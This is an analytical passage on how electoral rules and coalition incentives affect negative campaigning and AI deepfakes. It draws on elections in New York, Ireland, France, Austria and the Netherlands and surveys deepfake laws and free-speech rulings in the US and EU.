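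The ranked primary led two candidates to cooperate. Eleven days before the vote, Zohran Mamdani, a state assemblyman, and Brad Lander, the city comptroller, endorsed each other for second place. Mamdani won 44% of first choices, the former governor Andrew Cuomo 36% and Lander 11%. About two thirds of the ballots that later passed to one of the top two went to Mamdani, who won by 56% to 44%. Cuomo would have needed about three quarters of those ballots to overtake him, so Mamdani would have won even if they had split evenly. The official count therefore supports a weaker claim than Good Good Good's *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections*, which attributes Mamdani's victory to the coalition.

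Mamdani and Lander's cooperation did not extend to Cuomo. Lander attacked him throughout the campaign, and progressive groups urged voters to leave him off their ballots. A super PAC supporting Cuomo spent more than $20 million, much of it on ads against Mamdani. This pattern fits the candidates' incentives. Mamdani and Lander shared a pool of voters and could gain from each other's transfers, while both expected Cuomo to be in the final count. Vanden Heuvel's *Ranked-Choice Voting Is Already Changing Politics for the Better* described the same friendliness among New York candidates in 2021, when rivals named their own second choices and shared platforms.

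Cuomo then ran in the general election as an independent, against Mamdani and the Republican Curtis Sliwa. In October his campaign posted an AI-made video called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", in which fictional criminals endorsed Mamdani and a fake Mamdani ate rice with his hands. Many viewers condemned it as racist. The campaign quickly deleted it and said a junior employee had posted it by mistake.

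The comparison doesn't show that the ballot caused the difference, even though the fabricated video appeared under plurality. The November electorate was about twice as large and included Republicans, the stakes were higher, and video tools had improved. Cuomo would also have had much the same incentives under ranked voting, because he needed Sliwa's voters, and few of them would have taken offence at attacks on Mamdani. Under plurality, however, they could not rank him second, so he had to persuade them to abandon Sliwa outright, and he spent the final weeks arguing that a vote for Sliwa helped Mamdani. Sliwa still took about 7%. Mamdani won slightly more than half of all votes, so a ranked count would also have elected him.

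### A false withdrawal in Ireland

Ireland elected its president by ranked ballot on 24 October 2025. In the last days of the campaign, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, a fake Catherine Connolly, the left-wing independent who led the polls, said she was withdrawing, and fake versions of two RTÉ journalists reported her withdrawal. The video had nearly 30,000 views by the time Meta removed it. Connolly called it an attempt to mislead voters.

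The clip did not criticise Connolly, so most researchers would not count it as attack campaigning. But it would have served the same purpose by separating her from her supporters. No candidate had put their name to it, so voters had nobody to punish, and no electoral rule could have made its maker fear losing transfers.

A ranked ballot offers some protection against a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. Under plurality, a supporter who half believes the report must either risk wasting a vote or desert the candidate. With rankings, the supporter can still put the candidate first and somebody else second. In Ireland, Jim Gavin, the candidate of the governing party Fianna Fáil, really had quit the race in early October, too late to come off the ballot, and about 7% of voters still marked him first. Ranking doesn't help if the supporter fully believes the false report or stays at home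 because of it.

Gavin's exit left only two active candidates, Connolly and Heather Humphreys of Fine Gael. Connolly won 63% of first choices to Humphreys' 29%, so officials did not need to count transfers. Fine Gael had released a video attacking Connolly's past work as a barrister for banks in home repossession cases. With Gavin gone, the party had very few supporters of a third candidate to offend, and the ranked ballot worked like a plurality ballot.

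### What changes between two rounds

In both ranked-choice and two-round elections, an attacker has to win over the supporters of defeated candidates, but in a two-round election the attacker can see the first result before trying. The best evidence that politicians use this opportunity comes from *Keep Your Enemies Closer* (Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the manifestos that French candidates issued before each round of parliamentary and local elections between 1958 and 2022, and the websites of candidates for the United States House between 2002 and 2016, treating the party primary as the first round. In both countries, candidates moved towards the centre before the deciding vote, both in their political positions and in the complexity of their language.

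Candidates who move towards the centre may only be chasing the average voter, not responding to particular opponents. *Keep your Enemies Closer* (2023), the working-paper version of the study, tests this using close results in French parliamentary elections, where more than two candidates can reach the second round if each wins the votes of at least 12.5% of registered voters. Candidates just above and just below that threshold are very similar, but only those above it remain opponents. Candidates moved their platforms towards opponents who had narrowly qualified more than towards those who had narrowly failed. The American Economic Association, which published the final article, adds that French candidates will move left or right to counter a specific opponent, while Americans seldom move towards the other party's ideology and mostly adjust how simply they write.

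The study shows that candidates rewrite their message within days to suit the voters they now need, but it did not measure attacks. A candidate who borrows an opponent's pension policy can still call the opponent a crook, and may find it more useful to do so once their policies look alike. With AI, a campaign could tailor its message to each group of voters whose candidate was eliminated, either to win them over politely or to frighten them about the remaining opponent.

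In a two-round election, frightening a rival's supporters about the remaining opponent may be easier than winning them over, judging by the French parliamentary election of 2024. The far-right National Rally and its allies led the first round with about a third of the vote. Left-wing and centrist candidates had spent weeks attacking each other, and the centrists had described part of the left as a danger to the country. Within two days, more than 200 candidates from the two camps withdrew from the second round to avoid splitting the vote against the National Rally. Enough voters then backed candidates their own side had been denouncing that the National Rally finished third in seats. The earlier attacks hurt those candidates less than one might expect, because the voters disliked the National Rally more.

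A serious objection to relying on second rounds for civility is that the votes an attacker later loses depend on who else reaches the second round. If that opponent alarms a defeated candidate's supporters, they will forgive many of the attacks on their candidate. An attacker who expects such an opponent can attack freely in the first round.

American run-offs haven't kept fabricated material out of campaigns either. Texas parties hold one when nobody wins a majority in the primary, but Ken Paxton's campaign still shared its fake clip of John Cornyn before the first round. Alabama's AI raccoon appeared during a run-off, when only two candidates were left and neither needed to be anyone's second choice.

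Two-round elections give voters more time to learn that an attack was fake. In France, if a fabricated video is released before the first round of a presidential election, journalists have two weeks to expose it before the deciding vote, and a finalist caught faking must then seek votes from the victim's supporters. Under plurality or a ranked ballot, everyone votes once, and the exposure may come too late. But a fake released on the eve of the second round leaves as little time for exposure as one released on the eve of any other election.

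## Proportional representation and coalition government

In a run-off or ranked-choice election, an attacker may need votes from supporters of the rival it attacked. Under proportional representation, it may need the rival itself as a coalition partner to form a majority. Many political scientists therefore expect proportional systems to produce gentler campaigns. The evidence is mixed, and almost all of it predates generative AI.

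### Why attacks should pay less

Attack campaigning seems to have helped the uninvolved challenger in the Italian town of Cava de' Tirreni. This kind of spillover should be a bigger risk under proportional representation, because small parties can win seats and so have a reason to keep running.

Coalition bargaining adds a second risk. Walter and van der Eijk point out that in a two-party system, winning votes, holding office and deciding policy usually go together. They may not when nobody expects a majority, because the largest party may end up in opposition while a much smaller one gets ministries. An attack that wins seats can therefore still leave the attacker with less power.

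Prospective coalition partners have only a few leaders, who follow the campaign closely. They usually know who attacked them, whereas many of the voters whose transfers decide a ranked-choice count never notice. But leaders also want office, so they have a strong reason to forgive an insult if doing so would put their party in government.

The need for coalition partners may also redirect attacks without reducing them. Suppose left-wing parties A and B hold 28 and 20 of 100 seats, and right-wing parties C and D hold 30 and 22. If A attacks B and takes three of its seats, the left still has 48 and A has annoyed its only ally. If A attacks C instead, and C loses one seat to A and two to B, the left has 51 and can govern. A wins fewer seats but gets into government, and B's gains, which would have hurt A in a mayoral race, help it. In *Negative Campaigning and the Logic of Retaliation in Multiparty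 Competition*, Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and Müller (2016) likewise argue that attacking a party in the same bloc may only move voters around within the bloc. Where parties form two stable camps, coalition politics gives them little reason to avoid attacking the other camp.

### Parties that nobody will govern with

Suppose a party values a place in government as much as 20 extra seats. An attack would win it one seat, but if prospective partners learn who was behind the attack, the party's chance of joining the government falls by 15 percentage points, a loss worth 0.15 × 20 = 3 seats. A party with no prospect of governing would not face this loss.

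| Attacker | Chance that partners learn the source | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely partner, attacks openly | 100% | 3 seats | 2 seats worse off |
| Likely partner, attacks anonymously | 20% | 0.6 seats | 0.4 seats better off |
| Party that nobody will govern with | 100% | none | 1 seat better off |

The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why hiding an attack's source from coalition partners matters as much as hiding it from voters. The likely partner loses by attacking openly but gains by attacking anonymously, which AI makes easier.

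Politicians' tweets fit the idea that outsiders attack more. *Who Attacks, and Why?* (Hartman and Törnberg, 2025) used a small version of GPT-4o to find attacks on opposing parties or politicians in 18 million tweets written by members of parliament in 19 European countries between 2017 and 2022. In tests on earlier campaign messages, the model performed about as well as human coders, and labelling all the tweets cost $156. The share of tweets containing attacks was about 7 percentage points lower for parties with government experience than for other parties in the same country. After adjusting for government experience and hostility to elites, the estimated share was 35.7% for radical right parties, 28.8% for radical left parties and 20.6% for conservative parties.

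The 7 points are not a clean measure of the need for partners, because governing parties also have achievements to advertise, which may make them more positive even where they never need a coalition. A better test would compare opposition parties that might soon govern with those that never will. Hartman and Törnberg recorded whether a party was in government in 2019 but not how likely each opposition party was to enter government.

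### Are campaigns less negative under proportional rules?

New Zealand provides the best evidence that campaigns are less negative under proportional representation. It elected its parliament by plurality until 1996, when it changed to mixed-member proportional representation. More parties won seats, and coalition and minority governments followed. Ridout and Walter (2015), in *Party system change and negative campaigning in New Zealand*, analysed more than 250 ads and party election broadcasts from 1969 to 2011, covering nine elections under the old rule and six under the new one. The advertising became more positive after 1996. Because the study covers a single country, differences between national cultures can't explain the result.

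The largest comparison between countries found no such difference. *Attack politics from Albania to Zimbabwe* (Valli and Nai, 2020) used 1,321 scholars' ratings of the campaigns of 404 leading candidates in 84 national elections, held in 71 countries between June 2016 and December 2018. On a scale from 1 (very positive) to 7 (very negative), candidates under proportional representation scored 0.22 points more negative than candidates under plurality or majority rules, after adjustment for incumbency, ideology, the number of serious candidates and other differences. The margin of error runs from about 0.11 points more positive to 0.55 points more negative. The data are therefore consistent with proportional rules making campaigns slightly more positive, but not much more positive. By comparison, incumbents were 0.40 points more positive than challengers.

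The average hides a difference between left and right. Under plurality and majority rules, a candidate's place on the left–right scale made little difference to the tone of the campaign. Under proportional rules, candidates became clearly more negative the further right they stood. Valli and Nai's estimates imply these gaps:

| Candidate's position | Tone under proportional rules, compared with plurality or majority rules |
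|---|---|
| Far left | 0.29 points more positive |
| Centre | 0.19 points more negative |
| Far right | 0.67 points more negative |

Valli and Nai had predicted the opposite, reasoning that voters who choose a party list care less about individual candidates, so a candidate's ideology should matter less. One possible explanation is that proportional rules let the far right run as a separate party with few prospective partners, whereas under plurality many of its politicians have to join a larger party to win anything. But then the far left should also have become more negative, and it did not. Distance from the centre in either direction raised negativity by about the same amount under both kinds of rule.

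*The macro-level driving factors of negative campaigning in Europe* (Papp and Patkós 2018) falls between these two results. It examined statements by political actors during 18 campaigns in nine European countries, using a graded measure of how far a system's seat shares depart from its vote shares rather than dividing countries into proportional and non-proportional. Campaigns were slightly more negative where the gap was larger. As the number of parties grew, attacks first became rarer and then, in very fragmented systems, more common again. Papp and Patkós explain this pattern by coalition strategy. When there is a moderate number of parties, each rival may be a future partner, but when there are a great many, some are unnecessary to any possible government and the others can attack them freely.

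If so, having more parties would not reliably mean fewer attacks. But 18 campaigns are too few to easily separate the effects of national characteristics that tend to occur together, such as disproportional electoral rules and a small number of parties. Papp and Patkós also found more attacks where voters were less polarised, because parties there compete for the same people. This conflicts with the idea that parties with similar views attack each other less to keep a coalition possible.

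Differences between countries with similar rules can be much larger than any of these effects. In Hartman and Törnberg's data, attacks made up 9% to 10% of politicians' tweets in Iceland and Ireland and 32% to 37% in Spain and Slovenia, though all four countries use proportional representation. The United Kingdom, which uses plurality voting, had noticeably low levels. Hartman and Törnberg suggest that British members of parliament tweeted a great deal about local matters, which lowered the share of attacks, and that two combative parties, UKIP and the Brexit Party, had no members in parliament to include in the data. They also cite later work by Jürgen Maier and Nai that did link majoritarian rules to more negativity, so even worldwide comparisons have produced mixed results.

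#### How both kinds of study could be right

A before-and-after study and a comparison between countries answer different questions, and each can mislead. The table gives invented figures for the share of campaign messages that contain an attack. Two different explanations would produce the same numbers.

| What is really going on | Plurality countries | Proportional countries | New Zealand before | New Zealand after |
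|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rules cut attacks by 5 points, but the countries that use them would otherwise be 5 points more hostile | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Proportional rules change nothing, and New Zealand was calming down anyway | 30% | 30% | 30% | 25% |

Comparing countries can't show whether those that adopted proportional representation would have had nastier campaigns without it. They might have, for instance if they were more divided to begin with. Valli and Nai adjusted for several differences between countries, but they could adjust only for those they had measured. One adjustment may even hide part of the effect. Proportional rules are supposed to calm campaigns partly by increasing the number of parties, and holding the number of serious candidates constant excludes that part of the effect. The excluded part is probably small, since the number of candidates made almost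 no difference in their results.

The New Zealand study can't show what would have happened without the reform. New Zealanders voted for the change in 1993 after years of anger at both major parties. If that anger had made the last plurality campaigns unusually bitter, later campaigns would have calmed somewhat under any rule. Parties also changed leaders, advisers and media between 1969 and 2011. A stronger design would add a similar country that kept its electoral rule over the same years, such as Australia. Huet-Vaughn and Hou made this kind of comparison between American cities that adopted ranked ballots and neighbours that did not.

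The studies also measured different things. Ridout and Walter analysed ads and broadcasts, while the scholars in Valli and Nai's survey judged whole campaigns, including their harshness, but only for leading candidates. Party leaders could therefore become more polite in their official ads while their campaigns as a whole stayed just as hostile.

### Austria, where future partners attacked each other

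Austria is a good place to look for whether parties attack less when they may need each other as coalition partners, because it elects its parliament proportionally and usually has coalition governments. Dolezal and colleagues coded 6,750 press releases that the parties issued in the last six weeks of the 2002, 2006 and 2008 campaigns. The share that attacked a rival was 41% in 2002, 50% in 2006 and 40% in 2008, about the same as the share of ads containing an attack in two-candidate American primaries. The comparison is rough, because parties write press releases to interest journalists, who tend to cover conflict.

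Each release carried an exact time, so the researchers could see how parties responded to attacks hour by hour. An attack made its target 47% to 80% more likely to attack back within the next hour, depending on the year. In 2002, the chance that a party would attack a particular rival in a given hour rose from 4.4% to 7.8% if that rival had just attacked it. As in the close American House districts, the attacker has to expect a reply, which reduces the payoff from attacking.

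Some parties responded to an attack by attacking a party other than the attacker. In 2002 and 2008, being attacked raised the odds of doing this by more than a third. Large parties tended to ignore small ones, perhaps because beating a small rival brings few votes and answering it brings it attention. Cheap AI production would make it easier to answer every rival, but large parties would still have this reason to ignore small ones.

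The two largest parties, the Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party, fought each other hardest in all three campaigns. In 2008 they were governing together, and the odds of an attack in any given hour were nearly eight times as high between them as between otherwise similar pairs of parties. They had been equally prominent opponents in 2006, and they formed a government together after both elections.

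The Austrian case shows that offending a potential coalition partner is less risky when that partner has few alternatives. Since 1986 the Social Democrats had refused to govern with the far-right Freedom Party, so they had few alternatives to the People's Party. A party that its rivals need in order to govern may therefore attack almost as freely as one that will never govern. The insults may still have done damage later, since the government formed after the 2006 election broke down in conflict within two years.

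Valli and Nai cite research showing that Austrian party leaders leave attacks on opponents to lower-ranking politicians. This also limits the damage, because a leader who has not attacked can negotiate with the target's leader after the election and, if necessary, disown a junior colleague who did. The data cover only leading candidates, so they may understate how negative parliamentary campaigns were, but probably only modestly, because the scholars Valli and Nai surveyed rated leaders and their parties much alike.

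### Attacks in Irish multi-seat districts

Ireland's single transferable vote makes it especially easy for voters to punish a party for attacking its rivals. Someone annoyed by their favourite party can rank it second or third without wasting the vote. Lower rankings matter because only 13.3% of the members elected in 2016 reached the quota on first choices alone.

Duggan, Crepaz and Kneafsey (2024), in *Going negative when spoiled for choice?*, tested how supporters of two rival parties react to attacks. Between February and May 2022, 1,597 people who had voted for Sinn Féin, then the main opposition party, or Fine Gael, which was in government, named their preferred party. Each then watched a video of up to a minute in which one party attacked the other over housing policy or integrity. The researchers had edited these from videos the parties posted on Facebook and Instagram. Afterwards,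 participants ranked the parties as they would on a real ballot. The attacks lowered the target's support among its own voters, but lowered the attacker's support among its own voters by about as much, so the net gain was roughly nothing.

The real videos and real ballot make this more convincing than a test with invented candidates. But the study measured how far a participant's original first choice fell in the ranking, so the result could stay level or go down but never up. Some of the decline on both sides may therefore be ordinary indecision between two questions. The study also left out supporters of all other parties, who supply many of the transfers an attacker needs. It can't show whether attacks spoil coalitions, because Fine Gael had refused to govern with Sinn Féin and the two had no partnership to lose.

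### AI images in the Dutch election of 2025

The Netherlands fills 150 parliamentary seats by proportional representation and always has coalition governments. The Party for Freedom (PVV), Geert Wilders's far-right party, came first in 2023 with 37 seats and joined a government, then left it over asylum policy, according to DutchNews (2025). That led to an early election on 29 October 2025.

Two days before the vote, DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025) reported that two PVV members of parliament, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, had secretly run a popular Facebook page since 2014. The newspaper de Volkskrant had identified them. The page was full of AI-made anti-immigrant material, and its main target was Frans Timmermans, who led the joint Green and Labour list, GroenLinks–PvdA. One image, which showed police leading him away in handcuffs, drew more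 than 800 likes and at least ten death threats. According to DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader*, others showed him handing a white man's money to a Muslim couple and posing under the word "CORRUPT".

These images were character assassination, and Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) reports privacy specialist Bart Schermer's view that they were also unlawful. GroenLinks–PvdA went to the police. Wilders, who had earlier shared material from the page on X, apologised to Timmermans and called the two members' conduct "inappropriate and scandalous", but announced no measures against them.

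#### A large audience without advertising

*Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025*, by a group of researchers and campaigners who monitored social media during the election (HEIO Consortium, 2026), describes the page as the most popular political page in the Netherlands. It had 74 million views between June and October, or nearly half a million a day in a country of 18 million people. The page's owners drew this audience by posting pictures that cost almost nothing to make. Rival parties could not have bought the same attention on Facebook, because Meta and Google had stopped accepting political ads in response to new European transparency rules.

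The page's views don't show that it persuaded voters. Many must have come from the same people returning to a page whose name announced its support for Wilders, and the page did little to reach undecided voters. AI images were also a small part of the campaign. The monitors collected more than 65,000 posts from 3,448 political accounts in the last six weeks and confirmed AI imagery in 845 of the posts, about 1.3%. Manipulation came from more than one side, since about 23,000 accounts from Vietnam had spent a month liking posts on Timmermans's own page.

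None of the posts that the monitors reported to the platforms through official channels came down, but the two politicians' page disappeared shortly after journalists contacted them.

#### Did the images cost the party votes?

There is no sign that the scandal reduced the PVV's vote. The party had already fallen to about 27 seats in polls in August, two months before outsiders knew who ran the page, and it won 26. Many people had made up their minds by the time the story broke, and some may never have heard it. The final result can't isolate the effect of a scandal that lasted two days.

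| Party | Part in the affair | Seats in 2023 | Seats in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | Two of its members ran the page | 37 | 26 |
| GroenLinks–PvdA | Target | 25 | 20 |
| D66 (centrist liberals) | None | 9 | 26 |
| JA21 and Forum for Democracy (right-wing) | None | 4 | 16 |

The result fits spillover, since the attacker and the target both lost while uninvolved parties on both sides of them gained. It also fits an election in which the page never existed, since the PVV had just brought down a government and D66 ran a successful campaign. Timmermans resigned as leader on election night, and no one can say how much five months of fake pictures contributed. The right-wing gains do show how uncertain the attacker's reward is, because a voter whom the page made angrier about immigration could choose among three parties that promised to be tough on it.

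#### Coalition partners had already left

The images can hardly have cost Wilders a place in government, because in June, after he brought down the cabinet, his largest partner, the conservative-liberal VVD, had already ruled out governing with him again. A week after the election, Wilders complained that it was unjust to exclude parties in advance when the PVV and D66 had probably finished as the two largest, according to the official record, Officiële bekendmakingen's *Verslag gesprek de heer G. Wilders met verkenner W. Koolmees* (2025). D66's leader, Rob Jetten, became prime minister and the PVV went into opposition.

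Coalition bargaining restrains parties like the PVV least. The PVV had no partners left to lose, and the target led a party that would never have governed with it. Secrecy would have protected it even if it had still had partners. Boon and Crijns also took the Austrian division of labour a step further. Austrian leaders let junior politicians put their own names to attacks, but Boon and Crijns attacked anonymously, and Wilders could share whatever suited him. Hartman and Törnberg mention his earlier habit of retweeting supporters' more extreme views, and the Netherlands was the only one of their 19 countries where politicians' retweets were more negative than their own tweets.

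Parties that need coalition partners also use AI. In September 2026, The Hague Insider's *How AI-generated posts revived Rob Jetten's 'Robot Jetten' problem* described revelations that hundreds of posts linked to Jetten and D66 were AI-made. The posts made him seem scripted, which is embarrassing but no obstacle to a coalition. If coalition bargaining affects AI campaigning at all, it should affect what parties make with AI more than whether they use it.

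#### Nobody to punish the two members

Dutch voters choose a candidate on a party's list, but the order of the list decides who gets most of the seats. Boon was 23rd on the PVV's list, so he was elected when the party won 26 seats. A supporter who disliked what he had done could not easily vote against him without abandoning the party. His name was also already on the ballots, so any discipline had to come from Wilders. Star Tribune's *7 lawmakers quit Geert Wilders' far-right party in stunning setback for Dutch anti-Islam firebrand* reports that seven of the party's members of parliament quit in January 2026, but Brussels Signal's *Wilders facing rebellion from disaffected party members* (2026) gives their reasons as the election defeat and Wilders's dominance of the party, not the images.

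Parliament's own inquiry stalled in September 2026. Boon, who was still a member, refused to talk about the pictures, according to Drimble's *PVV-kamerlid weigert te praten over AI-plaatjes van Frans Timmermans* (2026). Members are supposed to cooperate with the integrity board, but it could not make him speak. Drimble's *PVV´er Boon wilde collega-Kamerleden thuis opzoeken na klachten AI-beelden* (2026) adds that he had wanted to visit fellow members of parliament at their homes after the complaints about the images.

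## Laws on AI campaign content

Voters and coalition partners had little power to punish the two Dutch members of parliament who ran the page of fake Frans Timmermans pictures, so his party went to the police. Content rules, meaning laws and platform policies that ban, label or restrict particular campaign material, add a possible penalty for an attack without changing what a vote is worth. The penalty can apply under any electoral system, whether or not the attacker needs anybody's votes.

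### Five kinds of rule

| Kind | Example | Who must act | When | Penalty | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Minnesota | Anyone who spreads a deepfake to influence an election | 90 days before an election or party convention, and during absentee voting | Criminal conviction, and loss of office for state and local candidates | Earlier fakes |
| Label | Colorado | Whoever distributes the deepfake | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Fine | Labelled fakes, which can keep running |
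| Sponsor identification | "Stand by Your Ad" (federal) | Candidates and groups that buy ads | All year | Fine | Unpaid posts, and the donors behind a group |
| Takedown duty | California's AB 2655 (struck down) | Large platforms | Within 72 hours of a report, near elections | Court order | Television and mail |
| Platform policy | Meta, Google | Advertisers | All year | Rejected ads | Most unpaid posts |

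#### Bans and labels

In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 American states with election deepfake laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Twenty-eight require a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon's law as a ban, but OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) describes it as a disclosure law. By August, federal courts had blocked the laws in California and Hawaii, leaving 29 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

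Most of the laws with a time limit cover the 90 days before a vote. In 2026 that period began on 5 August, while Texas's 30-day ban began on 4 October. The Republican Senate committee released its fake James Talarico in March and Citizens for Sanity posted its six ads in June, so the Texas ban covered neither release. Short windows are defensible because most of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades within a month or so, and a late fake leaves the victim little time to reply. But a video posted in June is still online in October, and Tuquero quotes the communication researcher Zelly Martin, who thinks much of the damage comes before the Texas ban starts.

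Many laws also apply only if the sponsor meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters, which is hard to prove. FiftyPlusOne notes that Spencer Pratt, the Los Angeles mayoral candidate, might not have needed to label the AI videos he shared if he didn't intend to do either.

Penalties range from small fines to prison, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. Colorado's law sets the fine for an unlabelled paid deepfake at 10% or more of what the sponsor spent promoting it, so a sponsor who spends $500,000 would owe at least $50,000. If only one unlabelled ad in five led to a fine, the expected cost at that minimum would be $10,000, or 2% of the spending, which is too little to stop an attack that a campaign expects to work. Minnesota's threat to remove a winning candidate from office is far more serious, but it can't deter an outside group.

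#### Naming the sponsor

The best-known American rule on ad sponsors is "Stand by Your Ad", part of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002. A candidate for federal office who buys a television ad must appear on screen, or speak over a picture of themselves, and say that they approve the message. The statement must also appear in writing for at least four seconds. A candidate who attacks an opponent without this statement can lose the right to the cheapest advertising rate. An outside group must name itself and state that no candidate authorised the ad.

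Unlike most AI laws, the rule requiring an approval line in ads works through backlash, because it shows voters whom to blame. The line may also make attacks on an opponent's policies more credible. *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness* (2018), by Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher, found that it did, apparently because viewers took it as a sign of official regulation. Viewers learn little from the line about a group such as MAGA KY, and nothing about the donors of a group that reports them after the vote.

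#### Takedowns and platform policies

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed. The federal Take It Down Act covers non-consensual intimate images rather than election material. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

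Federal law forbids broadcast stations to censor an ad from a legally qualified candidate, so they have to air a candidate's deepfake, but they may refuse one from an outside group. Targets of a super PAC's ad can therefore press the station to reject it, which they can't do when the sponsor is the opposing candidate.

Google has required election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic content since late 2023, and Meta has required the same for political and social-issue ads since early 2024. Both rules depend largely on advertisers telling the truth about their ads. They also do little about ordinary posts, such as those that monitors reported without success during the Dutch election.

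### What federal law covers

The United States has no general federal law on election deepfakes. Axios reported in August that House Democrats planned to push for one in 2027 if they regained power.

Older laws cover some AI campaign content. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI voices in automated phone calls are "artificial" under an existing telephone law, as *Deepfake Crackdowns* describes. The commission then fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

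Federal election law also bars a candidate from fraudulently speaking in an opponent's name on a matter that damages the opponent. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 that this ban applies whatever technology the candidate uses. The ban covers one danger of ranked ballots, a fake attack that a rival releases under another candidate's name. The safeguard is weak, however, because the commission lacked enough members to impose penalties for much of the 2026 campaign.

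### Free-speech rulings

#### California and Hawaii

The fullest court analysis concerns AB 2839, a second California law, which let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California sided with three plaintiffs, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr Reagan".

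Mendez first found that the law depended on what a speaker said and whom it hurt, because it punished a fake likely to harm a candidate but not one likely to help. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling reason to restrict speech and must choose the least restrictive way to do it. He accepted that the state had a compelling reason, citing the fake Biden calls and evidence that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them from voting.

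The law failed the second requirement. Candidates could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The state could also have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, or let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. Mendez thought California had not shown that fact-checking and replies would fail. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts.

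California argued that satirists only had to add a label. Judge Mendez replied that a label of the required size would fill the screen in many videos and "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague because nobody could say in advance whether a fake would do harm. For example, a fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, the video that led to the case.

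The vagueness problem affects any law that singles out attacks. The payoff from an attack depends on who sees it and which candidates they would otherwise support, so a court can't easily measure the harm either. Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs, but officials are unlikely to enforce a law that a federal judge has found unconstitutional.

Hawaii's law made it a crime to recklessly spread a deceptive election deepfake unless it carried a label in letters at least as large as any other text. It also required an edited video to cite its original sources. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in January because it discriminated based on content and speaker.

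One plaintiff's planned post shows how hard it is to separate satire from deception. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Dawn O'Brien wanted to post an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green, whose re-election she opposed. Her friends might laugh, but a stranger who saw the image without context could easily believe it. She had decided not to post it while the law was in force, and the law's critics considered that deterrent effect censorship.

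#### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's ban survived its first appeal on procedural grounds, without a ruling on whether it violates free speech. Kohls had labelled his Harris video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, shared Musk's post. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that Kohls could not sue because a reasonable viewer would not believe a video labelled as parody, so the ban did not cover it. Franson could sue, but she had voted for the law and waited more than 16 months to ask for an emergency order against it.

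In Minnesota, the same video may be legal when its maker posts it and criminal when someone else shares it without the label. An expert for the state argued that replies can't keep up with deepfakes, but his statement cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and the trial judge excluded it, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls and Franson. A separate challenge by X also failed to block the ban because the company could not show that the law was likely to harm it, Weld (2025) reports in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

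Some courts have restricted labeling requirements as well as bans. Montana requires a disclosure on election material that uses deepfakes. Dan Bartel, a former legislator who runs a political committee, sent mailers attacking three candidates. The law's sponsor, Janet Ellis, said the mailers added gay and LGBTQ material to real pictures of the candidates, and stressed that the law would have allowed them with a disclosure (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*). In September 2026 a federal judge limited enforcement of the law (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (MediaPost, 2026) describes the law as covering negative ads, so like California's, it treats attack and praise differently.

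### Europe, South Korea and South Australia

The European Union has two relevant laws. One, a regulation on political advertising, has applied since 10 October 2025. A paid political ad must carry a label and show who sponsored it, what it cost and which election it concerns. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data for targeting and bars sponsors from outside the EU during the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. The regulation led Meta and Google to stop accepting political ads in the EU.

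The AI Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. Companies that make AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the output, although an amendment gave them a few more months for generators already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Obvious satire or fiction still needs a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which addresses one of Mendez's objections to California's label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. People acting privately are exempt, so a candidate's supporter who makes a deepfake of a rival may not have to disclose it.

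The Dutch election of 2025 and the Hungarian election of 2026 both took place before these duties began, so neither provides evidence of their effects. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt that the marking rule addresses a threat that never really materialised, and that it will mostly burden people who use AI properly.

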